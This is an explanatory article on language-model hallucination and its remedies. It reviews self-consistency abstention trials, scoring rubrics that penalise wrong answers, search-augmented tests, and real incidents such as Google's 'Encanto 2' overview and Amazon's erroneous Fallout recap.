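In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to make models abstain more. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, independently. The same model then compared the two answers, kept the first if it judged that they agreed, and otherwise abstained.

The researchers ran the trial in February 2026 on four models. For each, they published the share of right answers and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the error rates below, which may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

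| Model | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check | Right, without the check | Right, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, because a second attempt produced a different answer or none. Most of the remaining third were errors that the model made twice, which this method can't detect. The check removed only a third of Claude's errors. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions without the check, and those may have included many that it would have answered inconsistently.

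The check also discarded more than a quarter of Grok's right answers (13 points out of 49), presumably because the other attempt had usually failed. Some of these answers would have been lucky guesses, and others would have been facts that Grok could recall only some of the time. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check.

Having a model abstain when its attempts disagree works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. In the blogger's *Seinfeld* test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly said that George took the polygraph test in 19 of 30 attempts. If the other 11 correctly named Jerry and attempts are independent, two attempts would agree on George about 40% of the time and on Jerry about 13% of the time. By abstaining the rest of the time, the model would make fewer errors overall, but 75% of the answers it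 still gave would be wrong, up from 63%.

An episode summary is harder to check this way, because two summaries rarely mention the same things and someone has to match them detail by detail. Two answers that people got about *Gilligan's Island* shared an invented coconut plot but had different episode numbers. Comparing them would have exposed the conflicting numbers but not the invented plot.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

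The same trial tested what Kalai and colleagues call an *open rubric*, which is a statement of the scoring rules in the prompt itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points if it gives that answer. This is more than zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With penalties of 3 and 9, the thresholds are 75% and 90%. (The prompts in the trial offered partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which leads to the same thresholds.)

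Stating the rule helped even without the second answer. With a penalty of 1, the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rose from 2 to 22 for Grok, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 7 to 14 for Claude and from 43 to 46 for Gemini. The questions were the same, so the models must have had some information about which answers were doubtful but not used it by default.

The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when they answered only once, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Answering twice improved the models' scores at every penalty.

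Open rubrics can also elicit correct answers that a model would otherwise not give. When the rubric gave credit only for correct answers, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Kalai and colleagues ran the same comparison on the two small OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results had differed so much in 2025.

| | GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, no rule stated | o4-mini, told to guess |
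|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini performed almost exactly like o4-mini. The two models evidently have about the same amount of knowledge, and their error rates had differed so much because o4-mini answered more often. Guessing added about 62 answers per 100 questions, and only about six of those were right.

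Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold. They also note that the right penalty depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false figure for how many people an elevator can carry. An invented sitcom scene is closer to the acronym, so a company might reasonably let its chatbot guess more about television than about elevators. The chatbot should then say when it is guessing, but this trial sorted answers only into right, wrong and abstained, and had no category for hedged answers such as "I think it was poker."

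### The same models with web search

Neither of these remedies gives a model a fact it lacks, but a search can. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. In the trial by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got 49% right. The two tests used different settings, so the gap of about 46 points isn't an exact measure of what search adds. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, which leaves little room for improvement. For short questions whose answers can be found by searching, most errors come from lacking the fact and disappear when the model can look it up.

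Fan and colleagues wanted a test that search wouldn't make easy. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looked up and read the sources. For programming, the judge marked each response as a whole. For the other subjects, it counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim.

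Search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025. None of the questions concerned television, and asking a model to cite sources from memory is unusually demanding. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 family's rate is about 1% even without search.

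Most of the mistakes that remain after a search are of a different kind, in which the model cites a suitable source but adds something that isn't in it. In one example, a model correctly identified the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the questions as time-sensitive, although SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. The judge is less reliable on this kind of error. It matched human markers on 87.9% of decisions about content, compared with 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was right. Errors also increased later in the conversations, as models built on their earlier mistakes. Thinking reduced errors, as it does in tests of recall, but more thinking effort didn't always reduce them further.

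Asking who takes the polygraph in *Seinfeld* resembles a SimpleQA question, because one page of a fan wiki answers it. Asking for a storyline to be traced through a whole season is closer to *HalluHard*, because the model has to combine several pages and can add a detail that none of them contains.

### A sequel that only fans had written

Search also depends on what people have put online. In December 2024 the journalist Jason Schreier read in Google's search results that Disney's *Encanto* had a sequel, then concluded that Google's AI had made it up. Willison (2024), in *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, repeated the search and got the same result. The "AI overview" described *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, in which an older Mirabel and her grandson José lead the Madrigal family. It listed the directors and gave the film as "scheduled for release" on August 25, 2024, which had already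 passed.

The overview linked to a page on Idea Wiki, where fans post ideas for sequels and series that don't exist. The release date came from the box of imaginary facts on that page. Some readers objected to the word "hallucinates", because the model had summarized the pages that the search system gave it, as intended. Willison accepted that this wasn't a classic hallucination from memory, but still counted it as a bug in Google's system as a whole. People often search for sequels and television seasons that nobody has made, so the system should be built to handle unreliable pages about them.

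The model had a source and followed it, so the error is not a confabulation as defined here. It is closer to the false premises in the *Sopranos* test, because anyone who types "encanto 2" is already assuming that there may be a second film, and the search found a page that supported that assumption. The same risk applies to television because fan sites, which are often the best source on a minor subplot, can also host seasons written by fans. A system that can't tell a recap from fan fiction may do worse with search than without it.

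### A recap set in the wrong century

The best source for an episode's plot is the episode itself. In November 2025 Amazon introduced Video Recaps, short AI-made videos that help viewers catch up before a new season. According to PPC Land's *Prime Video introduces AI powered video recaps for season catch ups*, the system picks out a season's main plot points, finds matching clips, and adds music, dialogue and an AI-generated voiceover. It builds on X-Ray Recaps, an earlier feature that writes text summaries. Amazon says X-Ray Recaps analyzes video segments together with subtitles or dialogue. ETCentric's *Amazon Prime Introduces GenAI ‘Video Recaps’ for TV Series* points out that Video Recaps requires a model to take in a whole season.

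One of the first recaps covered *Fallout*, a series set after a nuclear war. By November 24, a viewer had posted a complaint about two errors, and in December GamesRadar+'s *The official Fallout season 1 recap is filled with AI* confirmed them. The recap placed Cooper Howard's flashbacks in the 1950s, but they take place in 2077. It also said that at the end of the season, the heroine, Lucy, had to join Cooper, now known as the Ghoul, or die. In the show, he invites her to help find the man "behind the wheel" in New Vegas.

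Both errors start from something on the screen. SFRA Review's *Fallout, season 1* (2024) describes the flashbacks as showing a 21st-century society that looks like a "retrofuturistic 1950s America", and the system may have dated the scenes by their appearance. A viewer quoted in TV Insider's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered ‘Fallout’ Recap After Angering Fanbase* reported that the recap first described the setting as "1950s-esque" and later as the 1950s. If the viewer is right, the system had an accurate description and then dropped the qualifier.

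The second error is misinterpreting a scene. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), which used transcripts from 88 shows to study small models, notes that characters usually convey plot details indirectly in dialogue. Even with the full script, a model still has to infer, for example, whether an offer is a threat.

Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout* found that Amazon had removed the recaps for all five test shows (*Fallout*, *Bosch*, *Upload*, *The Rig* and *Jack Ryan*), at least from the web version. Engadget asked Amazon why, and Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Prime Video Quietly Removes AI-Generated Video Recaps Following Major Errors* reported that the company had made no official statement. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the model misread the season or wrote the narration from a poor intermediate summary.

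### A story that wasn't in the broadcast

A model's memory can also interfere with its use of a text it has been given. In 2023 the GDELT Project, which analyzes world news coverage, gave ChatGPT the transcript of an American evening news broadcast in pieces and had it update its summary with each one. The project's *Hallucination In Summarization* reports that ChatGPT first summarized the lead story correctly, saying that a suspected Chinese spy balloon was floating over the United States and the Pentagon was considering shooting it down.

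After receiving a later piece of the transcript, ChatGPT instead wrote a summary in which China tested a hypersonic missile, which the broadcast never mentioned, and had shot down an American weather balloon the week before. The passage used British spellings, although the program was American, and resembled 2021 reports in the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*. ChatGPT had probably learned the missile story in training and repeated it because the transcript mentioned China, the Pentagon and something in the sky.

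GDELT ran the test six times. Five of the final summaries contained invented material, including a satellite that could launch weapons, and the sixth left out the balloon. The errors always appeared at the third step, when ChatGPT was working from new text and its own earlier summaries. The same test had produced no such errors a month earlier, and this was a 2023 chatbot, so the count doesn't indicate how current models would perform.

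Models can also add material from memory when they summarize television plots. *NexusSum* (2025) compared ways of summarizing long stories and found that a model given a plain request included content from other episodes in its summary of one episode, along with predictions about what would happen next. Unless the transcript recapped those other episodes, the model must have supplied that content itself. For *Integrating Video and Text* (2025), researchers watched a 2005 episode of the soap opera *Guiding Light* and marked the visual details in several models' summaries, including some that the models had invented. Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered more of the real details from a screenplay made from the video and transcript than from the video and transcript directly.

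*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes part of the problem to post-training, which it says can make models silently override a supplied document. One remedy it tests is an instruction to report only what the document states, without judging whether the claims are true. That instruction would suit summaries of fiction, since much of what they should report is false in the real world.

These studies don't provide an error rate for summaries of television episodes, and neither does *LongNovel* (2026), a large test built from novel passages of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of its 600 test summaries contain errors, but its makers chose that proportion and planted some of the errors themselves. They tested whether models can spot a bad summary when they have the text, and they report that current models find this hard. A second model checking the first one's recap would face the same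 difficulty.

### Looking things up, and knowing when to

In the programmers' discussion of the *Gilligan's Island* question, one argument for looking up trivia was that it would avoid wasteful retraining. Developers would otherwise have to keep retraining their largest models to store recent events, when a small model that handles language well could read about them. The SimpleQA results support this view, since a model that can search gets nearly all of those questions right.

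The same discussion raised the objection that a model must first recognize that it lacks the answer. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could switch off the signal that normally leads to "I can't answer", so the model might not recognize this. A famous show's title might keep a model from searching in the same way, though those experiments didn't test it.

A company can avoid this by having its chatbot search every time, as some products already do. That would probably be enough for the mind-reading question. It is less certain to work for a long summary, because the page the search finds may cover only the main plot. The model then has to detect that a subplot is missing and either search again or leave it out. If it fills in the subplot from memory, the user sees a cited recap that includes an invented scene.

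Another suggestion was to give the model a list of the real episode titles to choose from. This is promising because, in the recall experiments, models that struggled to name a subject from its details did much better when they could pick it from a list. With such a list, Gemini could not have answered "The Mind Reader", which isn't an episode. But a list of titles contains no plots, so the model could still pick "Seer Gilligan" and get the plot wrong by describing the coconut.
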